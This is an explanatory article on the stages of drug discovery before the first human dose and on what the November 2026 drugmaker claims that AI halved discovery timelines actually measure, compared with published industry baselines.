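# What the November 2026 claim of halved drug discovery timelines measures, compared with preclinical industry norms

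## What happens between the start of a drug project and the first human dose?

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe, and the first human dose divides the process into two stages. Before that dose, scientists decide what in the body the drug should act on, look for a molecule that does so, improve the molecule, and test in animals whether it is safe enough to give to people. Clinical trials in volunteers and patients follow, and then a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug.

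In November 2026, Reuters reported that top scientists at seven large drugmakers say artificial intelligence has cut the time they need to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026). What that reduction means depends on which events mark the start and end of the period, and drug companies have several to choose from for each.

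The pre-human span runs from the start of a project to the first human dose. Its first part, discovery, ends when the company selects a drug candidate, the single molecule it will prepare for human trials. The second part, preclinical development, runs from that selection to the first human dose.

Suppose a company wants to develop a once-a-day tablet for a chronic kidney disease. The tablet will contain a small molecule, a compound that chemists can build in a series of reactions and that is usually compact enough to enter cells.

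### Choosing a target

A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. In the invented project, it is an enzyme that seems overactive in diseased kidney cells. Biologists might have found it by analyzing published data, or by noticing that people with a certain variant of its gene get the disease more often.

A link of that kind is only a lead, so biologists test whether changing the enzyme changes the disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual methods, which are breeding mice that lack the gene, silencing the gene with short pieces of RNA, or blocking the protein with an antibody. Biologists can be much more confident when several methods produce the same result. *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, part of the Assay Guidance Manual edited by staff of Eli Lilly and the US National Institutes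 of Health, lists seven criteria for a validated target, including commercial considerations such as patents and market potential.

If the answers are good enough, management approves the project and gives it chemists and a budget. Project approval is the natural place to start measuring a timeline, but doing so leaves out the work of building evidence for the target, which Hughes and colleagues note can take many years and often happens in universities. Novartis, for example, gave Reuters a figure for the time from "project start" to a drug candidate. It also said that AI tools had helped it find five targets for kidney disease. The figure leaves out any time saved on finding those targets, unless Novartis starts its projects before it has a target.

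### Finding a hit

Next the team needs an assay, a laboratory test that gives a measurable signal when a compound blocks the enzyme. Some projects end here because nobody can build a reliable one. Once the assay works, robots can test the company's stock of compounds, typically 200,000 to more than a million, according to Hughes and colleagues. Teams can also screen a smaller selection, or start with a computer screen of compounds.

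A hit is a compound that acts on the target in a first test. Many apparent hits are false. Some interfere with the assay's signal, and others have degraded in storage, so a freshly made sample shows no activity. The team therefore retests the hits at a range of concentrations, tries them in a second kind of assay, and sorts them into families with similar structures. The stage ends when the team decides which families to pursue.

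A timeline measured from the "first hit" could start at either of two points, because the Assay Guidance Manual uses "hit" in two senses. Its glossary applies the word to putative activity in the first large screen. Later, the same chapter reserves it for a molecule of confirmed identity and purity that works consistently in a secondary assay.

### From hit to lead, and from lead to something like a drug

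A lead is a hit good enough to be worth improving. The most visible difference is potency, or how little of the compound is needed to produce an effect. According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits usually work at micromolar concentrations and leads at nanomolar ones, which are roughly a thousand times lower. The Assay Guidance Manual also calls for evidence that chemists can make the lead, that it is stable, that it has little effect on other proteins, and that its chemical family has some effect in living animals. When a compound meets that standard, the team commits to lead optimisation, in which it repeatedly changes the molecule until it is potent, selective, safe and absorbable enough to develop.

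Hughes and colleagues describe a real project to block a certain receptor. The early hits blocked it, but at a high concentration they also blocked 30 of 63 other receptors and transporters by more than half. The chemists suspected that a chemical group shared by all the hits was responsible, and modifying it improved selectivity. But the compounds still acted on hERG, a channel that the heart needs for its rhythm, and little of a swallowed dose reached the blood in rats. More rounds of changes produced a compound that kept its potency and had much less effect on hERG. Over 40% of a swallowed dose of this compound reached the bloodstream in rats, and about 80% did in dogs.

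Chemists balance 20 or 30 properties of a molecule at once, according to Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis. She explains in *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery* that improving potency may ruin stability, and fixing metabolism may introduce toxicity. The final molecule is usually a compromise.

### One design-make-test cycle

Chemists make these improvements in rounds called design-make-test cycles, which many scientists call design-make-test-analyse cycles. For the kidney project, a round might go like this.

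The chemists have a lead that blocks the enzyme, but the liver breaks it down too quickly. They draw perhaps 40 variants, each with a change near the spot where they think this breakdown happens, and pick 15 to make. Software may rank the variants by predicted potency or by how hard each one is to synthesise. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* describes a public project to find a COVID-19 drug in which models ranked compounds in both ways, experienced chemists chose which to make, and a contract laboratory made them.

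Making a new compound is slow. It typically takes at least three reaction steps and averages around six, according to Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) in *Query Matters*. They assume each step takes a day, which they call a significant underestimate for any chemistry that needs a new route or better conditions.

The compounds then go to testing. One assay measures how well each variant blocks the enzyme, and others measure the properties that determine whether it could work as a tablet. *A Fully Integrated Assay Panel for Early Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics Profiling* describes the standard panel that AstraZeneca runs every week on its newly made compounds, which covers solubility, affinity for fat, binding to blood proteins, and how fast human liver extracts and rat liver cells break the compound down. Williams and colleagues say in-house results at a large company typically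 arrive within a week, while results from outside laboratories can take much longer. By these numbers, making and testing alone take about two weeks for a six-step compound, even if every reaction works the first time.

Finally the chemists study the results. Perhaps four variants resist breakdown by the liver, but three of those have lost their potency. The fourth becomes the starting point for the next round. The rounds continue until a compound has all the properties the project requires, or until the team runs out of money or gives up.

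So the time a project spends on this work is roughly the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each. In an invented example, six cycles of ten weeks take 60 weeks. Halving either the number of cycles or their length reduces the total to 30 weeks, and halving both reduces it to 15.

Faster chemistry, shipping and testing shorten each cycle, while better choices about which compounds to make reduce the number of cycles. The best choice is not always the compound with the best predicted score. Williams and colleagues simulated the process, using a calculated binding score in place of laboratory tests. Their program learned faster and eventually found more strong binders when it picked the compounds with the most uncertain predicted scores than when it picked those with the best predicted scores.

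Counts of cycles can mislead because a batch of 15 compounds and a batch of 150 each count as one cycle. A team can therefore reduce the count by making more compounds each time. The arithmetic also applies only to the part of the project that runs in cycles, not to validating the target or to the work after the candidate is chosen.

### Selecting the drug candidate

Eventually the kidney team has a few compounds that look promising as medicines. The Assay Guidance Manual says that many projects bring as many as seven to ten molecules to this point, and that most companies select one, with one backup. The manual's criteria are whether the compound works in animals, whether its effective dose is far enough below a harmful one, whether a factory could make it to the standard required for human trials, and whether it would interact badly with other drugs. A committee reviews the evidence and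 decides whether the compound goes forward.

Hughes and colleagues estimate that about 10% of small-molecule projects in industry produce a candidate, so an average time "to candidate" covers only those that succeeded.

The date also depends on company policy. Hughes and colleagues note that some companies run certain safety tests before they name a candidate and others run them afterwards. A company that moved a month of animal studies from before that decision to after it would report faster discovery, but patients would not get the drug any sooner.

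### From candidate to first dose

*What is preclinical research*, an explainer from the Italian drugmaker Angelini Pharma, describes the studies done before a drug candidate is chosen as non-regulated. The safety studies that follow must meet good laboratory practice, a set of legal requirements for staff, facilities, equipment, written protocols, reports and quality checks.

The main animal studies of the kidney compound now begin. Companies generally test at least two species, one rodent and one non-rodent, because a drug may affect one species differently from another, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. The studies measure how much of the drug the animals absorb, how they break it down and excrete it, and what harm it does. Many of these studies have fixed lengths. Meanwhile, other teams manufacture the drug for the trial, make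 it into tablets, and write the trial plan.

All of this goes into an investigational new drug application, or IND, the US filing that must clear before human testing starts. Europe and Canada have equivalents. An IND contains the animal results, the manufacturing information, and the trial plan, with details of the doctors who will run the trial. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the company must then wait 30 calendar days while the agency reviews the filing for safety. If the agency sees an unreasonable risk, it can impose a clinical hold, which the company must resolve before going ahead. If the agency does not object, the trial may begin once an ethics board has also reviewed it.

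Then a volunteer swallows the first tablet. This is the first-in-human trial, and it is what "entering the clinic" literally means.

Antibodies and other biological drugs take a different route to the same filing. Living cells produce them, so "make" in the cycle means growing cells and purifying a protein. To find a candidate, scientists may search a huge library of antibodies for ones that stick to the target. Antibodies cannot cross cell membranes, which mostly limits them to targets on the cell surface or outside the cell, so they could not reach the kidney enzyme if it sits inside the cell. However, they rarely bind to the wrong protein. Hughes and colleagues say that fewer protein drugs fail once the target is known. A shift towards antibodies could therefore change a company's average times, regardless of the software it uses.

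### Where a clock can start and stop

| Event | Use | What the resulting figure omits |
|---|---|---|
| Project approval | Start | The research that led to the target |
| First hit | Start | Building the assay and most or all of the screening |
| First synthesis of the eventual candidate | Start | Every earlier compound, including all the failures |
| Selection of the candidate | End | Regulated safety studies, manufacturing and the filing |
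| IND submission | End | The 30-day wait and the start-up of the trial |
| First human dose | End | Nothing within the pre-human span |

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How AI is transforming drug discovery*, from July 2024, quotes two AI drug companies on their speed. BenevolentAI took two years from bringing a project into its portfolio to a "clinical quality candidate". Lantern Pharma needed around three years to get each of three drugs into clinical trials. These figures aren't directly comparable, because BenevolentAI's ends before the regulated safety studies and the filing, and Lantern's has no stated starting point.

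Stages also overlap. The Assay Guidance Manual recommends starting some tasks "at risk", before the team has made the decision that would justify them. This shortens a successful project without anyone working faster, but if the project fails, the company has wasted the money it spent on those tasks.

### What "preclinical" and "early" refer to

"Preclinical" has two meanings, and people rarely say which they mean. In the wide sense, it covers everything before human testing. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) uses this sense in reporting a survey in which AI compresses "preclinical costs and timelines". In the narrow sense, it covers only the work after the company has its candidate. In RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook for regulatory specialists, a compound moves into preclinical research once the company has identified it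 as the lead candidate. Hughes and colleagues use both senses within a page. Their abstract counts target identification among the "preclinical stages", while their introduction describes a finished candidate's "progress into preclinical". Halving preclinical time in the wide sense is a far bigger achievement than halving it in the narrow sense.

"Early-stage" is even more ambiguous. The Reuters story first uses it for work that precedes clinical trials, then for most of the AI-enabled drugs already in clinical testing, where it presumably means the first human trials. The FDA also uses it for those trials.

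The term "early discovery" should be narrower, but it isn't always. *A New Drug Discovery Platform* describes early drug discovery as running from generating hits to optimising leads. Roy (2018), in *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia*, explains that in universities it can end well before that, at a probe, which is a compound good enough for studying a target but never intended as a medicine. Sanofi's forecast in the Reuters story is about "early-discovery timelines" and gives no start or end point. On any of these readings, early discovery excludes the animal safety studies and the IND, so even if Sanofi halved it, the time to a first human dose would fall by less than half unless the later work also sped up.

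## What exactly did the drugmakers say in November 2026?

Reuters published its story around 20 November 2026, the week of the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 trillion stock market debut. Much of the story is about whether Anthropic, which had recently opened its own laboratory, would be a rival or a partner to the big drugmakers. The claim about timelines is in the opening sentence, but the numbers that might support it come further down, and only three of the seven companies supplied any.

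### The opening sentence

The Reuters article, as reprinted by Ya Libnan, opened by reporting that AI had sped up early-stage work "at some of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies this year". The companies' top scientists said it had cut the time they need to "produce new molecules and move them into the clinic" by as much as half.

Reuters lists seven companies one sentence later, in connection with a different claim. GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi all say they have moved beyond using AI for routine tasks like preparing regulatory filings, and now use it to design molecules, pick out the most promising ones and spot safety risks. Reuters says only that "some" companies have become faster, and doesn't report that each of the seven has halved its timelines. Nor does any scientist in the story say that AI has halved the time it takes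 to get a new molecule into the clinic.

"As much as half" is a maximum, so it is true if even one company halved the time for even one step. Reuters may have meant any of several figures. Novartis gave a range of durations whose lower end is half the old duration. Novo Nordisk said it had halved the length of each design-make-test cycle. Sanofi also mentioned a half, but as a possibility within five years.

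The words "this year" are also odd, because a company can only time a project once it has finished. A team that took 18 months to reach its drug candidate in November 2026 started in May 2025. An average over finished projects therefore describes work that mostly began before 2026, and drugs already in the clinic began earlier still. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile a count of 129 AI-enabled drug candidates, told Reuters he expects a sharp rise in AI drugs entering trials over the next one to three years, which would mean that most of the effect on clinical trials has yet to appear.

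Chinese outlets picked up the story within days. 东方财富网's *全球大型药企称人工智能正在缩短药物研发周期* (2026) translates "the clinic" in the opening sentence as the clinical trial stage, which is the natural reading. The headline of 凤凰网's *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026) says roughly that ten years' work on one drug has been cut to two. No company claimed anything like that. The ten years presumably come from the lobby group PhRMA, whose estimate of 10 to 15 years to bring a drug to market Reuters also quoted. The two years look like Novartis's time to reach a drug candidate, a stage long before a drug reaches the market.

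### Novartis's average

Fiona Marshall said the average project at Novartis used to take three years to get from its start to a drug candidate, and now takes between about 18 months and two years. This was the most informative figure in the story, because no other company gave Reuters a start point, an end point, and both the old and new durations.

Even so, Reuters didn't report how many projects went into the average, which years it compares, or whether it mixes small molecules with antibodies. The average was also given as a range, which is strange because a fixed set of projects has only one average. Perhaps the figure differs between disease areas, or Marshall was giving a rough figure from memory. It is probably safest to treat it as an internal statistic that an executive quoted loosely.

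Marshall and Novartis had made similar claims earlier in the year without giving a number. In an article for the January meeting of the World Economic Forum, Marshall wrote that getting from a promising hit to a true drug candidate can take several years, and that AI can reduce that time "dramatically". Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* (2026), a company page from July, mentions fewer iterations and shorter cycle times.

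The January article also describes how Novartis found its five kidney disease targets. The team used AI to simulate switching thousands of genes on and off in diseased kidney cells, and to mine the scientific literature and genetic data. This produced several dozen candidate genes, which were tested in miniature kidneys grown in a dish. The team settled on the five targets in under a year. For a project that lasts only 18 months, it matters a great deal whether the timeline includes a search like that.

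Marshall has also used "discovery" for a much longer span. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Marshall had suggested AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline. A three-year process can't be shortened by five years, so "discovery" there must start much earlier than Novartis's project start or end much later than the drug candidate. Because the two statements measure different spans, they don't show that Novartis has already achieved about a third of its goal.

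### Novartis's other figure, from its chief executive

On 23 November, a few days after the Reuters story, the Financial Times published an interview with Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. Narasimhan mostly argued that technology companies are too optimistic about how soon AI will cure diseases, because scientists understand so little of human biology. The interview also included a figure for early research.

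Novartis thinks AI can take up to two years off a phase that normally lasts about four years and comes before human testing, according to *Novartis vd* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report of the interview. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026) describes the four years as an average and calls the phase early drug discovery before human trials.

This sounds like the Reuters claim with numbers added: four years cut to two before clinical trials begin. However, "can" and "up to" describe the most that AI might save, and Narasimhan didn't say that the average had fallen to two years. Neither report makes clear that the four years run up to the first human dose. They may end when a drug candidate is chosen, which also happens before human trials.

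Marshall's figure helps show which reading is plausible. If both executives count from the same event, and Narasimhan counts to the first human dose, then a project before AI took three years to reach a candidate and about one more to reach that dose. If AI saves the full two years, the whole span now takes two. A candidate that arrives after 18 months leaves six months for the regulated animal studies, the manufacturing and the IND, and one that arrives after two years leaves no time for them. So the two-year saving applies only to the fastest projects, or the two executives were timing different spans, or both.

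(Narasimhan's better-known forecast, that AI will cut the entire route to market from twelve years to eight within a decade, is a separate matter.)

### Cycles at Novo Nordisk, structures at AstraZeneca

Novo Nordisk told Reuters that it used to need around eight design-make-test cycles of eight weeks each, and that AI had reduced this to three cycles of four weeks each. Reuters did not name a spokesperson for these figures.

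If the cycles run one after another, the total falls from 64 weeks to 12, the largest change in the story. But Novo didn't say where the cycles start or what they lead to. Eight cycles might once have taken a project from a hit to a lead, or from a lead to a drug candidate. It also isn't clear whether the numbers are an average, a typical case, or the best case so far. And Novo didn't say whether it now makes more compounds per cycle, which could explain some of the drop in the number of cycles.

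In its earnings presentation on 29 April 2026, AstraZeneca also reported a halving that has already happened. According to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*, the company's software Reinvent, which proposes new molecular structures, has halved the time AstraZeneca needs to identify structures that could become medicines. The executive who spoke to Reuters, Sharon Barr, said only that AstraZeneca uses AI in every part of its pipeline from discovery through development.

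AstraZeneca did not say how many weeks or months its halved timeline covers. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Reinvent was changing how fast the company could get "from concept to lead molecules". If that is the span, it ends before lead optimisation begins, so a company could halve it and still take most of its old time to reach a drug candidate. The Reinvent figure would then be a narrower claim than Marshall's.

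### Targets and forecasts

Sanofi's statement fits worst with the opening sentence. Matt Truppo, who leads computational and AI strategy for Sanofi's research and development, told Reuters to expect early-discovery timelines to shrink by 20% to 25% over the next two years, and possibly by half within five. The forecast covers more than 100 drug development programs. He added that it may take a while to extend the approach beyond the disease areas where Sanofi has the most data of its own.

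So at Sanofi, one of the seven companies on the list, the halving might happen by about 2031. Truppo's forecast also has no stated baseline. A 20% cut could mean 20% off the time Sanofi needed before it had any AI, or 20% off the time it needs now, which already reflects some savings. Sanofi told Reuters it had already saved at least a year on the asthma drug lunsekimig, but it did so by skipping a dose-selection study, so that saving doesn't measure the speed of discovery.

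On an earnings call on 30 April, Bristol Myers Squibb's chief executive, Chris Boerner, said the company aimed to use AI to halve the time it takes to select targets and design molecules, Fierce Biotech reported. Unlike most of the other figures, this one includes the time spent choosing a target. It has no stated baseline or deadline.

Boerner also expected a 30% reduction in "cycle times" compared with a few years ago. In context, he was talking about running clinical trials, whereas Novo's figure refers to design-make-test cycles. His 30% therefore doesn't apply to the time before the first human dose.

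Bristol Myers says its savings so far are more modest. According to EMJ GOLD's *AI infrastructure advanced drug discovery*, the company reported that AI agents save its scientists weeks of manual work by automating the search for targets and their validation. Its scientists also consult AI predictions before they design experiments, an approach the company calls "Predict First", which now informs every small-molecule program and most large-molecule programs. NVIDIA, which supplies the computers, repeats the claim about weeks of manual work in *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory* and adds that Bristol Myers has been running one of its large AI systems for about three years. Saving a scientist weeks of work doesn't necessarily shorten the project by weeks, because the scientist may have been waiting for an experiment to finish anyway.

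In November, Bristol Myers's chief research officer, Robert Plenge, didn't give Reuters a duration either. The company said that one of its candidates for sickle cell anemia would not have existed without its AI systems, which is a claim about what it can discover rather than how fast. Plenge said the next step was to connect the models to automated laboratories to make good molecules faster.

AstraZeneca also hopes another AI system will halve the time it spends on chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the work of figuring out how to produce a drug reliably and proving that each batch is good enough. Companies do part of this work before the first human dose and continue it during clinical trials. Of the companies' figures that bear on the time before the first human dose, only this one is specifically about work that mostly happens after a drug candidate is chosen, and AstraZeneca hasn't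 achieved it yet.

### GSK and Lilly

Neither GSK nor Lilly gave Reuters a duration. GSK's chief scientific officer, Tony Wood, described Anthropic as "another competitor". Earlier that year, in April, GSK's chief executive, Luke Miels, said that the company puts its best AI people on research and development, especially the earliest stage, according to Fierce Biotech. At London Tech Week in June, Eyal Itskovitz, a director of AI at GSK, said that agentic AI (software that carries out tasks of several steps on its own) already affects every one of the company's assets, according to City AM's *GSK says AI is reshaping drug pipeline as Nuvalent deal hits shares*. We can't tell from these statements whether GSK's projects have become shorter, because a tool can affect every project without speeding any of them up.

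Lilly's Aliza Apple runs TuneLab, which lets smaller biotech companies use some of Lilly's AI models. Apple's main point was that AI companies exaggerate when they claim the technology can cure all disease. "It would be great for them to cure one," Apple told Reuters.

Several of the scientists argued that decades of experience and data give their companies an advantage over newcomers like Anthropic, and the figures from Truppo and Marshall appear in the part of the story about that rivalry. Marshall said the change at Novartis came about because the company had long had a lot of data and could now use it in a more sophisticated way. The figures may still be right, but these executives were explaining why their companies would win, so they had little reason to mention projects that went slowly.

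### A forecast that still had years to run

Halving early-stage timelines was already a familiar idea by November 2026, but mostly as a prediction. In September 2025, 11 experts from contract research firms, biotech companies and brokerages predicted that AI and reduced animal testing together could cut timelines and costs by at least half within three to five years, according to Reuters' *AI-driven drug discovery picks up as FDA pushes to reduce animal testing* (2025).

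Reuters reported the prediction again in January 2026 in *Factbox-Pharma sector doubles down on AI amid hopes of slashing costs, timelines* (2026). By then it applied specifically to early-stage development, and the summary credited machine learning without mentioning animal testing. The horizon was still three to five years. Pinching (2026) gave the same forecast, with the same horizon, in *Bold rush*, published in the trade magazine PharmaTimes on 30 September 2026, but may have been repeating the earlier one.

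Less than two months later, Reuters reported that a cut of "as much as half" had happened this year. Progress may have come early at some companies, and Marshall's average is evidence that it did at Novartis. But the same story, which opens with the halving as a fact, includes Truppo's forecast for Sanofi, which has nearly the same form as the old prediction of a halving within five years. At least one of the seven companies was therefore still predicting the cut, as the whole industry had been in January.

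In July 2026, Axios reported a larger figure than any of these, from a survey of 80 biopharma leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. The survey found that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%. This is weaker evidence than a company's own average. It is another "as much as" figure, so it would be true even if one respondent said 70% and everyone else said 10%. It also combines costs and time in one figure and depends on what respondents believe about their companies.

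### The statements side by side

In this table, "measured" means only that the company presents the figure as a past result. None of the figures came with the underlying project data.

| Company | Start point | End point | Before | After | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis (Marshall) | Project start | Drug candidate | 3 years on average | About 18 months to 2 years | Measured |
| Novartis (Narasimhan) | Not stated | Before human trials | About 4 years on average | As little as 2 years | Estimate of the largest possible saving |
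| Novo Nordisk | Not stated | Not stated | About 8 cycles of 8 weeks | 3 cycles of 4 weeks | Measured, for cycles only |
| AstraZeneca (Reinvent) | "Concept" | Promising structures, probably leads | Not stated | Half | Measured, with no duration |
| AstraZeneca (manufacturing work) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Half | Targeted |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Target selection | End of molecule design | Not stated | Half | Targeted |
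| Sanofi | Start of "early discovery" | End of "early discovery" | Not stated | 20% to 25% less within two years, perhaps half within five | Forecast |
| GSK | None | None | None | None | No duration given |
| Eli Lilly | None | None | None | None | No duration given |

On the companies' own figures, the halving applies to discovery or to steps within it, but the opening sentence of the Reuters story stretches it to cover the whole process of getting a drug into the clinic. Marshall's average, the only measured one with a clear start and end, stops at the drug candidate, before preclinical development. Novo's cycles and AstraZeneca's structures also come before the candidate. Narasimhan's estimate may extend to the first human dose, but it is a maximum and came from a different interview.

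## How long did this work take before AI?

Of the seven companies, only Novartis told reporters how long a whole stretch of discovery used to take. For the other six, the baseline has to come from published industry figures. These range from 19 months to five and a half years, mostly because they measure different things.

Kimmitt and Vieira's literature review, *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (2020), found public data on how long clinical trials and regulatory reviews take, but very little on the time before them. Trials appear in public registries and regulators announce their approvals, but usually only the company knows when a project team started work. The lobby group PhRMA's estimate of 10 to 15 years doesn't help, because it covers the whole route to market.

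### Five and a half years, stage by stage

The most detailed baseline comes from a model of research productivity that Paul and colleagues published in 2010. As Kimmitt and Vieira report it, a project takes 12 months to get from a target to a hit, 18 from a hit to a lead, 24 for lead optimisation and 12 for preclinical development. That adds up to four and a half years from target to drug candidate, and five and a half to the first human dose.

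Paul and colleagues built the model with data on 13 large companies from the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum, which the consultancy KMR Group runs to compare drugmakers' performance. They added internal data from their employer, Eli Lilly, one of the seven companies in the Reuters story.

Kimmitt and Vieira describe the stage lengths as assumptions of the model, which seems right because every one is a multiple of six months. Averages from real projects would include figures like 13 or 20 months. If Paul and colleagues rounded each stage to the nearest half-year, the four-stage total could be off by as much as a year in either direction. The total also ignores any overlap between stages.

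Paul and colleagues assumed in their model that 80% of projects find a hit, 75% of those reach a lead, and 85% of those produce a candidate. Together, these rates imply that about half of all projects produce a candidate, whereas Hughes and colleagues put the share at about 10% for small molecules. The two groups probably count different things as a project. Perhaps the projects in Paul's model start only after a company has ruled out weak targets and unworkable assays, in which case the five and a half years leave out some of the early work.

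### Four years, from the same forum

The Forum's data also produced a shorter figure in *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target* (Bunnage, 2011), which reported a median of more than 13 years from the start of a project to the market. "Preclinical research" took about four of those years, and the clinical phases then took around nine.

The preclinical estimates differ, at four years and five and a half, but the totals nearly match once the clinical stages are included. Paul's model comes to 13 and a half years in total. The preclinical estimates may differ because Bunnage divides the total at a different point.

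In Paul's model, preclinical development takes one year, and clinical trials and the period from submission to launch take eight. Bunnage's nine years would match that total if they began when the company selected its candidate. The four years would then end at candidate selection and be close to Paul's four and a half. A chart in Bunnage's article supports this reading because it shows preclinical testing as the first stage that a development candidate enters. But the term "clinical phases" wouldn't normally include animal studies, which suggests that the nine years start after preclinical development.

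The arithmetic is probably the better guide, so the four-year figure may stop about a year too early to serve as a norm for all the work before human trials. Because both figures draw on the Forum's data, their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

### The Tufts studies

The longest series of estimates comes from economists working with the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, who needed development times to calculate what a new drug costs. A company spends money on a drug years before it sells anything, and the economists count the return investors could have earned elsewhere in that time as part of the cost.

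DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues (1991), in *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed 12 American-owned companies about 93 compounds first tested in people between 1970 and 1982. They used a separate Tufts database of approved drugs to calculate the average time from a compound's synthesis to its first human test, which was 42.6 months. That was 6.6 months longer than Hansen had estimated in 1979 for compounds that mostly entered human testing in the 1960s and early 1970s.

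*The price of innovation* (DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski, 2003) used a survey of ten companies about 68 compounds. It again took the pre-human time from the database of approved drugs, and the average rose to 52 months.

The most recent study put the average time from first making a compound to first giving it to a person at 31.2 months. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten companies about 106 compounds first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. This time the companies themselves reported the dates, and they gave both for 78 compounds.

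The 2003 average covers only drugs that regulators eventually approved, while the 2016 average comes from a sample in which most compounds never reached the last phase of trials. It isn't clear how much this difference affects the comparison. In their 1991 study, DiMasi and colleagues found that clinical trials took about as long for approved drugs as for the full sample. If the same is true of preclinical work, most of the drop from 52 months to 31 reflects a real change in how long companies took, whatever the cause.

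DiMasi and colleagues compared their result with one other study, from 2012, in which 17 compounds took an average of 37.9 months. They called the two results consistent, although the 2012 average is about a fifth longer and comes from a small sample.

Nobody outside the project can check the main figure, because the companies' data are confidential. Drug companies also help fund the Tufts center, and its cost estimates support the industry's argument that drugs are expensive to develop. A researcher who wanted to please the industry might overstate the pre-human period, because a longer period makes a drug look more expensive. But the 2016 study reported a much shorter period than the previous study did.

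### Why Tufts starts at synthesis

The Tufts averages are measured from a much later point in a project than Paul's five and a half years. In the kidney project, the Tufts measure would begin on the day a chemist first made the compound that ended up in the tablet.

DiMasi and colleagues explain that the period before synthesis varies a great deal and has no clear starting point. A synthesis date, however, should be in a laboratory's records. They accept that leaving out the earlier period makes their estimate of the cost of time somewhat low.

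The stages in Paul's model give a rough idea of when a compound is first made. Lead optimisation and preclinical development together take 36 months, so a compound first made 31 months before its first human dose would date from about five months into lead optimisation, which is plausible. A compound made 52 months before its first human dose would date from near the start of the hit-to-lead stage, which is surprisingly early for the molecule a company eventually develops.

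Projects may have been slower when companies were working on the drugs in the 2003 average. Companies may also have made some of those compounds for one project, stored them, and found a use for them years later. Under the Tufts method, all those years would count, even if nobody was working on the compound.

### Figures with uncertain start points

*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli and colleagues, 2020) draws on a commercial database of more than 50,000 projects. Kimmitt and Vieira report that in the study's latest period, 2010 to 2013, the median preclinical phase lasted 19 months.

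The database probably classes many projects as preclinical well before they have a drug candidate, so its preclinical duration is probably not a sound baseline for the time from candidate to first human dose. In the same period, 89.5% of its projects failed during the preclinical phase, compared with 31% in Paul's model and 36% in Bunnage's data. Its durations are also unusually short in general. The median first phase of human trials lasts five months in this dataset, compared with an average of 33 months in the 2016 Tufts study. One possible reason is that a commercial database may add a project only after the work has begun.

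Kimmitt and Vieira also cite Davis and colleagues (2011), who found that preclinical development took an average of 2.8 years for most drugs and 3.7 years for preventive vaccines. The first figure is about 34 months, which is close to the latest Tufts average but nearly three times Paul's 12 months. Paul's figure covers only the work after candidate selection, so Davis and colleagues probably started counting earlier.

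In *Adopting AI in Drug Discovery*, a Boston Consulting Group article, Ayers, Jayatunga and colleagues write that traditional companies typically need three to five years to identify preclinical candidates. They give no source. The range includes Paul's four and a half years but is wide enough to support very different claims. A project that reached its candidate in two years would have saved a third of the time by the lower figure and 60% by the higher one. Ayers and colleagues also urge drug companies to adopt AI, and a long baseline helps their case.

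*Tracking 20 Years of Compound-to-Target Output from Literature and Patents* gives an estimate of about five and a half years "from hit-to-candidate", two years longer than the total for the same stages in Paul. This may be a separate estimate, or it may be Paul's total for all stages with the wrong label. The other averages in the passage, 13.9 years for the whole process and six for clinical development, support the first explanation. Subtracting the six years and the five and a half from 13.9 leaves 2.4 years, which is about right for preclinical development and regulatory review combined.

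*Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* reports a survey in which four companies had finished lead optimisation. One took less than a year, one took between one and two years, and two took between two and four years. Paul's 24 months for this stage falls within that range, but results from four small antibiotic companies can't confirm an average for large drugmakers.

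Seven other companies in the survey were still optimising their leads. Six of them expected to finish within two years, but only half of the first group had finished that quickly. The samples are small, but they are a reason to be careful with baselines based on companies' expectations.

### Why the figures disagree

The two best-known baselines differ mostly because they start at different points. Paul's total is 66 months, 35 more than the latest Tufts average of 31. Paul's model includes 30 months for getting from a target to a lead, work that the Tufts average usually leaves out.

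The choice between an average and a median matters less, but it can still change a baseline by a year. Suppose five projects take 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 9 years. The median is three years, but the slow project raises the average to four. The Tufts figures are averages, while Bunnage's and Pammolli's are medians. A company that compared its new median with an old industry average could report an improvement even if its projects were no faster than before.

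The Tufts averages include only compounds that reached human testing, and Paul's total is the time for a project that passes every stage, so neither shows how much time a company spends, including on failed projects, to get one candidate. A rough calculation from Paul's success rates, assuming every failed project runs to the end of the stage in which it fails, gives about 6.7 years of project time per candidate. The successful project itself takes only 4.5 years. Both numbers are reasonable answers to how long discovery takes, but only the 4.5-year figure is comparable with a company's average time to reach a candidate.

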